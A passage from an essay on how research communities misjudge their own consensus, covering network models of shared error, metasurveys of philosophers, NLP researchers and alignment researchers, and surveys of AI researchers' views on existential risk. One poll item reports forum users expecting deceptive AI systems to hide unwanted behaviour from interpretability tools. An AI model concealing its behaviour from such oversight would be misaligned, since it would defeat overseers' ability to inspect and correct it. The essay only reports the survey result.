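One independent outsider is therefore worth more than any number of extra insiders. Adding the outsider's estimate to the 50 insiders' estimates can raise the effective number from 3.2 to 4.2, but only if the outsider gets far more weight than each insider. A simple average of all 51 estimates raises the effective number only to 3.3.

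In the formula, r is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. Fifty chemists who agree on the boiling point of water may each have worked it out separately and got it right. Researchers can estimate r on questions with known answers by checking whether the same people tend to be wrong in the same direction. There is no record of people's errors on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so any value of r for that question is a guess.

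### Independent impressions

A community can lower the correlation by asking its members for their independent impressions. Suppose a researcher's own reading suggests that some risk is 5%, but she settles on 15% out of respect for her colleagues. If she reports only the 15%, they may mistake their own influence on her for new support. If she reports both numbers, they can count the 5% as her contribution, and she can still act on the 15%. In the cascade model, this is like letting everyone see the clues as well as the choices, so that contrary clues keep accumulating and enough of them will change what people do.

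Without this kind of bookkeeping, people can hear their own opinions repeated back to them and take this as confirmation. Alice tells Bob, Bob tells Carol, and Carol tells Alice. In the forum comment *So, epistemically virtuous social graphs should contain no cycles?*, the writer jokes that people with a mutual friend should refuse to be friends. The writer also suggests, more practically, always citing one's sources, which would let Alice recognise her own opinion when it returned.

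Loops give extra weight to people with many contacts. Suppose one member of a group of ten talks to all the others, who talk only to that person. If everyone repeatedly averages their own estimate with those of their contacts, the group will converge on a single number, and the central member's first guess will account for 36% of it instead of an equal share of 10%. Zollman's 2025 review describes two experiments in which the estimates of real groups leaned towards the first guesses of the best-connected people. This extra weight would be an advantage if those people were also the most reliable.

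People who form their impressions independently can still make correlated errors. For example, two people who defer to nobody may make the same mistakes if they learned the subject from the same three essays.

### Whether researchers should share less

If communication spreads errors, a community might do better with less of it. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) showed that less communication can help even when people share only honest experimental results.

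His example has four medical researchers and a new treatment that is in fact better than the old one. They put the probability that it is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two who put it above 50% try the new treatment, while the others stay with the old one, whose success rate everyone already knows. Both trials of the new treatment come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so a better treatment gets two in a row 16% of the time. After all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is worth trying, and work on the old one can't correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have stayed at 56% and run another trial.

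Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes, with 10,000 runs for each. In some groups, everyone saw everyone's results. In others, the researchers were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, or were in a ring with one additional member whose results everyone saw. Groups in the plain ring found the better treatment most often and fully connected groups least often, but the plain ring groups took much longer. In the ring, only a researcher's neighbours saw an unlucky result, so someone usually kept working on the new treatment. Among all possible networks of six people, those with fewer links tended to be more reliable, and it made no difference whether the links were concentrated on one person.

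In these simulations the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports results for a much wider range of values. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and was gone at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.12%, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group 20.

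Limited communication therefore helps only where learning is hard, with few researchers, little data per round and theories that perform almost equally well. Zollman now accepts that the benefit depends critically on how difficult the problem is. In experiments, limiting information has also sometimes helped human groups solve difficult search problems. Small communities that work on questions with little data may well meet these conditions, so the reply by Rosenstock and colleagues doesn't rule the effect out for them. But the reply does show that the effect is a poor general reason for scientists to keep results from one another. In a related model, where some participants only want to win everyone else over to their own view, better-connected groups do better.

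This failure differs from false consensus in people's estimates of each other's opinions. When Zollman's researchers all abandon the better treatment, each may know exactly what the others think, so a survey of second-order beliefs would show no errors. Publishing everyone's opinions wouldn't help, because the group needs more trials of the treatment it has abandoned. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend keeping some stubborn or exploratory researchers at work on the less popular theory and requiring more data before anyone rejects it, while everyone continues to share all their results.

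## Surveys in which research communities predict their own views

Models can show how researchers might come to misjudge their colleagues, but not how often they do so or by how much. Metasurveys can measure both, because respondents give their own views and also predict everyone's answers. Philosophers, language researchers and the AI safety community have all run them.

### Philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers (2013) describe an influential survey of this kind in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* In late 2009 they emailed a target group of all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 931 answered 30 multiple-choice questions. Respondents could accept or lean towards a position, such as theism or atheism, or choose another answer, such as "undecided". In a metasurvey, philosophers estimated the percentage of the target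 group that would accept or lean towards each position. The metasurvey was harder, and only 216 members of the target group took it.

The philosophers greatly underestimated how many colleagues would choose answers like "undecided". After Bourget and Chalmers removed those answers and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%, the typical guess was still off by about 15 percentage points.

Philosophers made their largest error on aesthetic value. On average, they guessed that 68% of their colleagues thought it was subjective, but only 46% did. They also expected an even split over the analytic-synthetic distinction, the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, but 71% accepted it. On four of the 30 questions, their average guesses ranked the wrong view as the most popular. On 16 others, they correctly identified the majority view but underestimated its support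 by 4 to 21 percentage points. On five questions, their average guess was within 1.2 points of the actual figure.

Such errors can affect what philosophers write. Bourget and Chalmers imagine a philosopher who accepts the analytic-synthetic distinction and could use it to strengthen an article, but leaves it out only because she wrongly believes that most of her colleagues reject it. Philosophers can now look up how common many of these views are, and *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* extended the project to 100 questions and 1,785 philosophers.

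### Language researchers

The philosophers' example inspired a metasurvey in natural language processing (NLP), the field behind machine translation and chatbots. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They ran the survey in May and June 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Researchers were eligible if they had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on a mailing list, on Twitter, in chat channels, by personal email and with flyers at a conference, and gave $10 to charity for each participant. About 6,300 researchers were eligible, and 327 (5%) took part. Participants agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then predicted what share of eligible respondents would agree with each, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40%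 and so on). The team counted each prediction as the midpoint of its range.

The table shows some of the largest errors from both fields, along with two smaller ones that help to explain them.

| Respondents | View | Average guess | Actual share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% | +22 |
| Philosophers | The analytic-synthetic distinction is real | 50% | 71% | −21 |
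| Philosophers | Scientific realism is correct | 67% | 87% | −20 |
| Philosophers | Empiricism, not rationalism, is right about knowledge | 67% | 56% | +11 |
| NLP researchers | Scaling up existing techniques will be enough | 47% | 17% | +30 |
| NLP researchers | The field should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% | −29 |
| NLP researchers | The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% | −23 |
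| NLP researchers | Most work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% | −14 |

The scaling statement was that existing techniques would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP, given the data and computing power that could exist this century. Respondents expected the field to be almost evenly split on it, but only 17% agreed.

An unrepresentative sample could make accurate predictions look wrong. Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 58% of respondents were in the United States, where only 35% of the members of the field's professional association are. But if the predictions about scaling were right and 47% of the field agreed, people who agreed must have been only about a quarter as likely to respond as those who disagreed. 85% of academics and 68% of people in industry agreed with drawing more from other disciplines. Both figures are well above the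 predicted 53%, so the proportion of academics in the sample can't explain that error.

Michael and colleagues also suggest that people who are unsure may tend to guess near 50%. This would make respondents underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities, as they did on scaling, benchmarks and other disciplines. But it can't explain errors in the opposite direction. NLP researchers were evenly split over whether work on explainable models was on the wrong track, yet guessed that only 36% thought so. Philosophers expected a larger majority for empiricism than there was.

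More confident respondents were not more accurate. Those who were "completely confident" in their predictions were off by 20.9 points on average, while those who were only "slightly confident" were off by 18.5. Respondents did predict the field's views accurately on some familiar controversies. For example, they guessed that 49% thought language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% did.

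### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

In spring 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) present the alignment researchers' answers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, and the company published both groups' answers in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*.

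AE Studio recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. To be eligible, alignment researchers had to have current grant funding, and effective altruists had to spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They saw each statement first as "I think X" and later as "I think the community as a whole believes X".

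In 2024, most alignment researchers surveyed did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within five years, but they thought the community did. They also tended to reject the idea that alignment research and work on AI capabilities are mutually exclusive, but wrongly predicted that the community would endorse it. Two respondents found the questions about capabilities unclear, which may have added noise. Researchers were also more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected others to be. Views on AGI timelines in particular may have changed since the survey.

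The alignment researchers were much better at predicting which research agendas their colleagues favoured. They saw the most promise in evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, and in interpretability, which studies how the systems work inside. They saw the least promise in theoretical work. Their predictions closely matched this ranking, perhaps because researchers show which agendas they prefer when they choose what to work on, whereas they can keep their AGI forecasts to themselves.

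Effective altruists overestimated their community's support for longtermism. About 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45% disagreed. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermism was positive, and 35% thought it wasn't. In both cases, respondents expected the community to lean clearly in favour. They also rated how promising AI and existential risk were as causes, giving an average of 3.84 out of 5, but predicted that the community's average would be 4.43.

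Both groups also overestimated how much their community valued intelligence. The effective altruists' estimate was too high by a factor of about 2.5, and they underestimated how much their peers valued a strong work ethic, collaboration and people skills. AE Studio suggests that members see intelligence as necessary but not sufficient, while believing that others see it as nearly sufficient.

### The dispute over who answered

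Some readers doubted that the samples were representative. In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a person who had abandoned the survey partway through suspected that most respondents were junior and less involved. The questionnaire was long, and AE Studio was a little-known newcomer. The company replied that about 80% of the alignment sample had funding and about 75% had done alignment work for more than a year. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

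Another reader took the survey after seeing it promoted in the Slack channel of AI Safety Camp, a research programme that needed money at the time. The reader wrote that the $40 donation was a strong motive. The programme became the alignment respondents' most popular choice of charity, though only seven of 124 respondents said they were involved with it. The reader also found that about 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. The community's "true" opinion therefore depends on who counts as an alignment researcher.

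Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs larger surveys of effective altruists, raised a more serious challenge to the longtermism result. Its data included more than 500 people who worked at effective altruist organisations and about 800 who did direct work on a cause. Both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio replied that Rethink Priorities had asked how to allocate resources, whereas its own survey had asked how promising each cause was.

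AE Studio also pointed out that its respondents' predictions were closer to Rethink Priorities' earlier findings than their own views were. The company offered this as a check on its results, but it may also undermine them. If the larger surveys are more accurate, respondents may have judged the community correctly.

### What "the community as a whole" believes

AE Studio's wording can also make a community appear to have badly overestimated its own support for a statement when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose that 60 of a community's 100 members "somewhat agree" with a statement, the other 40 "somewhat disagree", and everyone knows this. Their own answers average 3.2 on the five-point scale. A member who takes "the community as a whole" to mean the majority can "strongly agree" that the community believes the statement, because she is certain that most members do. If everyone answers this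 way, the average prediction is 5. If the survey had asked what share of members agreed, everyone would have answered 60%.

"The community as a whole" can also mean its leaders, its funders or its most frequent posters. An effective altruist who knew that most members had doubts about longtermism could still say that the community favoured it, because its largest funder did. AE Studio noticed that the best-funded causes matched respondents' predictions better than respondents' own views. The company took this as a sign that members had mistaken the funders' priorities for everyone's, but some respondents may have been deliberately predicting the funders' views.

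This also makes the size of the errors hard to interpret. AE Studio writes that effective altruists predicted more than 40% agreement with the longtermism statements. But respondents didn't predict percentages, so that figure is probably the share who thought the community agreed. The AGI prediction is more informative because respondents got the direction of the community's view wrong, not just its strength. Some may still have been thinking of the most prominent voices, though. AE Studio would like communities to repeat such checks regularly and suggests that future respondents predict the full distribution of answers.

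### Projection or pluralistic ignorance

The findings that AE Studio describes as a "false consensus effect" look more like pluralistic ignorance. As in the research on student drinking, the alignment researchers expected others to hold views that most respondents rejected.

Projection can't explain the error about scaling in the NLP survey. Suppose that all the respondents who agreed with the statement chose the highest range, which counts as 90%. They made up only 17% of the sample, so they would have contributed 0.17 × 90 = 15 points to the average guess of 47%. The other 83%, who rejected the view, must then have guessed about 38% on average, more than twice its actual support. By similar reasoning, people who wanted the field to draw more on other disciplines can't have put support above about 62% on average, when it was really 82%.

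The NLP errors don't quite fit the definition of pluralistic ignorance either, because respondents expected an even split, not a majority for the other side. Some may have had no clear picture of the field. Those who favoured scaling may still have given higher estimates of its support than those who didn't, which would be the usual false consensus effect.

Bourget and Chalmers had individual-level data that could help separate the two. In an early summary, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, they asked whether philosophers' predictions favoured their own views. They later found a slight tendency to do the opposite. On average, philosophers underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points and overestimated support for opposing views by 1.4.

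This doesn't rule out false consensus, because the test measures the error and not the gap. In Ross, Greene and House's term-paper story, for example, the 80% majority underestimated its own side by 12.6 points, while the 20% minority overestimated its side by 34.1. The average error about one's own side was therefore

0.8 × (−12.6) + 0.2 × 34.1 = −3.3 points.

That is about the same as the philosophers' figure, yet the story produced a false consensus gap of 21.5 points.

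Arithmetic largely explains the philosophers' result. More people hold majority views than minority views, and philosophers underestimated most majorities, so on average they would have underestimated support for their own views even if their guesses had nothing to do with what they believed. Bourget and Chalmers's figures for the 30 questions imply that this alone would produce an average error of about −4 points, assuming that the people who made predictions held the same mix of views as everyone surveyed. The actual error was smaller, at −2.5 points, which hints at some projection.

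Consistent with this, they also found that philosophers who held some of the most underestimated views, such as the belief that we can know some things independently of experience, tended to make more accurate predictions overall. These philosophers may have projected their views onto their colleagues, which would have made their predictions more accurate, or they may have known the profession better. The philosophers surveyed probably had a mild tendency to project their own views and a much larger shared error about what their colleagues thought.

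A better test would compare, question by question, the predictions of people who hold a view with those of people who don't. AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so anyone could run this test for the alignment researchers, although the survey's vague wording would limit what the results could show.

If projection isn't the main cause, members may be mistaking the most prominent or best-funded position for the most popular one. This fits the errors about scaling and longtermism, and perhaps the one about AGI. But once the results are known, it is easy to find a prominent position that explains them. For example, NLP researchers underestimated how many colleagues thought the field was good for the world, and Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be too prominent in public debate. Respondents also underestimated how many thought that most NLP research was of dubious scientific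 value, which Michael and colleagues suggest may be because critics are less likely to speak up. Both suggestions could be true, but a proper test would measure each position's prominence independently of the survey results, perhaps by counting keynote talks or grants, and then check whether it predicted the errors.

### Predicting a survey on existential risk

Some members of the AI safety community have also recorded their predictions before seeing a survey's results. In *Metasurvey*, Grace (2016) invited readers to guess the median answers in a forthcoming survey of AI researchers, and cited the philosophers' errors as a reason to try it.

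In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI to estimate two probabilities. The first was the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was the chance of the same outcome because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied. Their average estimates were about 30% for the first and 40% for the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%.

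Before releasing the results, the researcher asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to predict them. One reader, whose own answer to the first question was about 4%, predicted a median of 6% and an average of 14%. Another, whose own answer was 20%, predicted a median of 10% and an average of 18%. The true median was 20%, and this second reader later couldn't remember why they had expected everyone else to be less worried.

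The survey's author had made the opposite mistake, claiming that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the first risk above 10%. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. The claim dated from 2017, and the author thought that views had probably shifted since then.

Projection could explain two of these errors, since the unworried reader guessed too low and the author, who considered the risk high, guessed too high. It can't explain why the reader who held the median view expected others to be less worried. Three people are far too few to show which error is more common.

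The correct prediction also depended on the survey. A similar survey of 75 researchers asked about existential catastrophe from AI in general, including through misuse. This broader question should have produced higher estimates, but the median was only 10%, so a prediction of 10% was correct for this survey but half the median of the first. One likely reason for the lower median is that MIRI staff, who were unusually pessimistic, made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer in the first survey and 2% in the second.

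### The alignment polls of 2026

In 2026 Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, compared the views of a panel of 14 researchers with those of Effective Altruism Forum users. The researchers responded privately to 14 statements. The forum users then voted on the same statements and one more, casting 1,444 votes in all. CaML scored the answers from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement).

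The groups differed most on whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than extra work on existential risks. The panel's average was +1.2 and the forum's was −1.2. Forum users were also more convinced that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Of the forum users who voted, 84% agreed, while the panel was close to neutral at +0.4.

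A forum user objected that about half of the panel worked on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, a far larger share than among alignment researchers in general. CaML accepted that the panel leaned towards s-risks and offered to say so more prominently.

CaML did not ask for predictions, so the polls show how the two groups' own views differed but not whether either group misjudged the other. The panel answered before the forum vote opened, so CaML could also have asked each researcher what percentage of forum users would agree with each statement, which would have made the exercise a metasurvey.

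## Surveys of AI researchers compared with the AI safety community

Surveys seem to disagree about how many AI researchers share the AI safety community's worries. In one, the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5%. In another, only about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. In a third, from 2026, leaders of the safety community gave a median estimate of 25%.

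None of these surveys asked respondents to predict what others believe, so the gap between 5% and 25% reflects a difference in respondents' own beliefs and is not evidence of false consensus. The surveys can still be used to check assumptions about the field. A safety researcher who assumes that the typical AI researcher puts the risk near 25% has probably misjudged the field, as has a critic who assumes that 97% of the field considers the risk negligible.

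### What each survey asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the survey behind the 5% figure. In October 2023, Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, and her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They offered payment, and 2,778 people responded. The team asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question had three versions, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

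The 3% figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a University College London survey. The researchers invited 99,516 AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which respondents answered in their own words. They didn't ask for probabilities. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers and alignment and control in 4.0%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for lost jobs.

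*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey on the reasons behind people's views. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. About 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks.

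The 25% figure comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field of existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly. The mean was 34%. The highest answer was 95% and the lowest was 5%, the same as the median author's answer in 2023.

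In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, unlike in all of these surveys, the same people answer questions repeatedly. It began in 2025 with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, plus 60 "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth round, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if it did, expected it by 2050.

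| Survey | Fieldwork | People asked | Responses | Response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% | Median 5% for extinction or similar, caused by AI |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 4,260 | 4.3% or 7.6% | 3.4% name existential risk as main worry |
| Field | Before February 2025 | Mostly authors of machine learning papers | 111 | About 10% | 43% say catastrophic risks are overstated |
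| Summit | February 2026 | Attendees | 59 | – | Median 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Standing panel | Over 300 experts on the panel | – | Median year for AGI, if it comes before 2100: 2050 |

### Why the medians can't be subtracted

The surveys asked different questions, so the results don't show that the safety community's estimate is 20 points higher than the field's. The Summit question didn't mention AI, so respondents could count nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which should push the Summit's figure up. Its 2100 cutoff should push the figure down, since most of the authors answered without a deadline. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

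The meaning of "disempowerment" is also unclear. One Summit respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped the future after humans were gone. The surveyed authors answered a question about "severe" disempowerment that was similar to extinction, and some may have had only the worst cases in mind.

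The size of the gap also depends on whether medians or means are compared. The median for Summit respondents was five times the median for the authors. The authors' mean was 16.2% on the version of the question with no deadline, and the Summit's mean was 34%, about twice as high. A minority of very worried authors raises their mean but hardly affects their median.

The two groups also answered more than two years apart, and AI changed a great deal in that time. A fair comparison would require asking both groups the same question in the same month.

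Dates for AGI are also hard to compare. The Summit's median was 2033 and the expert panel's was 2050, but the panel's figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who gave the panel's median answers, including an 80% chance that AGI arrives by then, would reach an overall 50% chance in about 2057. The panel's definition covered only non-physical work but required AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at no more than five times the cost. The Summit's definition was the ability to automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. Several attendees said that the physical jobs made their dates later, so the gap between the groups might be even larger under a definition limited to office work.

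A survey at a public talk at Harvard shows how much difference self-selection can make. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event. Even before Soares spoke, their median estimate was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a nearly identical question, though Kestin and Soares added the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and offered ranges to choose from.

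Before the talk, 93% of the 89 audience members polled agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 poll of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same sentence. The comparison is loose because the polls were two years apart and only four of the 89 were undergraduates. Still, people who chose to attend the talk shouldn't be treated as a representative sample of Harvard, and the views of people who chose to work on existential risk need the same caution.

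### Did the AI Impacts survey inflate concern?

Critics of the 2023 survey have objected to its questions and its respondents. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses that risk. Some questions also told respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted answering the survey because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations.

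O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for forecasts treats researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, this hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

Grace replied in 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. Every respondent also saw two different kinds of question about extinction, and the results were similar.

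The consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't fully resolve Dietterich's objections. Every version of the question mentioned extinction, so the results can't show what researchers would have said if nobody had brought it up. His objection about assuming superhuman machines is weaker against the 5% figure, because the basic question was about "future AI advances" of any kind.

Some respondents who aren't used to probabilities probably wrote 5% when they meant "almost certainly not". But it is harder to read 10% that way, and at least 38% of respondents gave 10% or more.

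Grace concedes that AI safety researchers were probably more eager than others to take part in the survey. However, only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median risk estimate was still 5%, so a small group of enthusiasts can't have produced the result.

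Ordinary researchers with mild worries may still have replied more often than those with none. Dietterich read the questions and declined to answer. About half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share of the field would be a third. For their true share to be only 10%, they would have to be nine times as likely to reply. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 75% of the worried researchers and about 8% of the others would have had to reply. An invitation that didn't mention risk seems unlikely to have caused such a large difference.

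Another objection is about the sampling frame. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, notes in Scientific American that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The complaint is fair if "AI researchers" should include ethicists, and even a 100% response rate would not have fixed the omission.

Grace in turn criticises the London survey, putting its response rate at 4% against 15% for her own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, because they count the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. The 4,260 responses they analysed give a rate of 4.3%. They offered no payment, and Grace argues that they did little to reduce or measure bias in who replied. O'Donovan and colleagues also assume some self-selection, since people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be typical. They invited a broader group than Grace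 did, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

### What an open question can reveal

The open question solves the problem that Dietterich raised because it didn't prompt respondents to think about extinction. Those who mentioned it were already thinking about it. If the field were preoccupied with existential risk, far more than 3.4% of respondents should have mentioned it. This is good evidence against any belief in the safety community that most AI researchers worry a lot about extinction.

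But respondents named only their single greatest worry, so their answers don't show how much each risk worried them. Most homeowners might say that damp or the mortgage worries them most about their house, and nearly all would still insure it against fire. Similarly, a researcher can think misinformation is the most pressing problem and also put the chance of extinction at 10%.

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents were therefore both hopeful and at least somewhat worried. The London team's finding that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks is consistent with this.

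The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One respondent's fear of "eventual disempowerment of humans", for instance, went under disempowerment. Together the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. That is still a small minority, but it is larger than any single category in the list. Malicious use would also grow if the team merged it with related categories, so the ranking depends as much on the choice of categories as on the researchers' answers.

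### Whom the Summit represented

Some readers doubted that the Summit's respondents represented even the safety community. One critic wrote that the organisers had mostly invited people from one intellectual cluster, which the critic roughly estimated accounted for 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent members of this cluster had also written memos for attendees, several of which argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent dictatorship. The critic saw an echo chamber when 73% of respondents then favoured more resources for that problem.

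The organisers accepted that they had selected for people focused on existential risk, but they thought the memos had less influence than the critic implied. They had picked a few memos for attendees to read at the start, but soon ranked the memos by attendees' votes, and some of their own picks did worse than others. They also thought it likely that many attendees had answered the survey before reading much of the material, though they didn't have full data. Their impression was that the leaders held a wide range of views.

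The spread of the risk estimates supports them on that last point, with a quarter of respondents at or below 14% and a quarter at or above 50%. But people can disagree widely about one question and still come from a narrow set of circles. Another commenter listed five groups outside the main cluster, including MIRI, Pause AI and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that two or three of the five were decently represented. The commenter judged diversity by whether the organisers had invited each group's sharpest critics of the majority view.

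The two complaints need different remedies. If the invitations favoured one cluster, a broader guest list would help. If attendees had absorbed the same memos, inviting more people wouldn't make their answers independent, and the organisers would need to collect answers before sending out the reading. Earlier surveys of safety researchers suggest that the guest list matters, since their medians ranged from 10% to 30% depending on the question and on how many MIRI staff replied. The Summit's 25% is within that range, but the community has no settled figure.

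### When a guess about opinion passes for a probability

In the first round of the expert panel, in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. It asked experts what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030, but the experts had estimated shares of panellists, not probabilities.

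The two can come apart completely. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of panellists to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to see it wrongly if it doesn't. Her best guess for the share who will choose "rapid" is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%.

A second expert is certain that progress won't be rapid, but he expects 24% of his fellow panellists to be excitable enough to say it was, so he also answers 24%. His answer matches the first expert's, even though the first expert considers rapid progress a serious possibility.

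The institute had asked for a second-order belief and reported it as a first-order one. After two forum writers spotted the mistake, the institute corrected its wording, so the 23% now refers to the share of panellists. At least one panellist admitted misreading the question too, and others probably did the same, so the average may mix answers to two different questions.

The institute asked panellists to predict the panel's vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives everyone's forecast something to be scored against. It also argued that asking about the group separates a stubborn panellist's own opinion from what the other experts will say. That holds only if panellists can keep the two apart, and research on projection gives some reason to doubt that they can. A panellist who expects rapid progress may overestimate how many others will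 come to see it. One critic suggested asking separately for each panellist's own probability and their prediction of the vote, so that the institute could score the forecasts and also check them for false consensus.

The median of 2050 for AGI needs a similar caveat. In that question, AGI arrives when more than half of the panellists agree that it has. The panellists gave a probability and a date for this event, which makes their answers easier to interpret, but they were still forecasting a group's verdict.

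### Has the field moved towards the safety community?

Grace and colleagues estimate that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. It had moved by only one year in the previous six years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 had views similar to those from the original two, so the wider sample doesn't seem to explain the change.

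Answers about timing depend heavily on how the question is asked, though. When the team asked in 2023 about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the predicted date was 2116. Researchers who chose a year for a given probability expected AI to outperform humans in 17 years, while those who chose a probability for a given year expected it to take 34. The shift between surveys is more trustworthy than any of the dates, because the questions stayed the same.

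The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, according to AI Impacts. Respondents came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming noticeably more afraid of it, at least by this measure. When many people answer in round numbers, however, the median could stay the same even if a growing minority of researchers were very worried. The group ran the survey again in 2024, and in 2025 Grace described those results as "coming soon". Kestin and Soares were still using the 2023 figures as their benchmark in March 2026.

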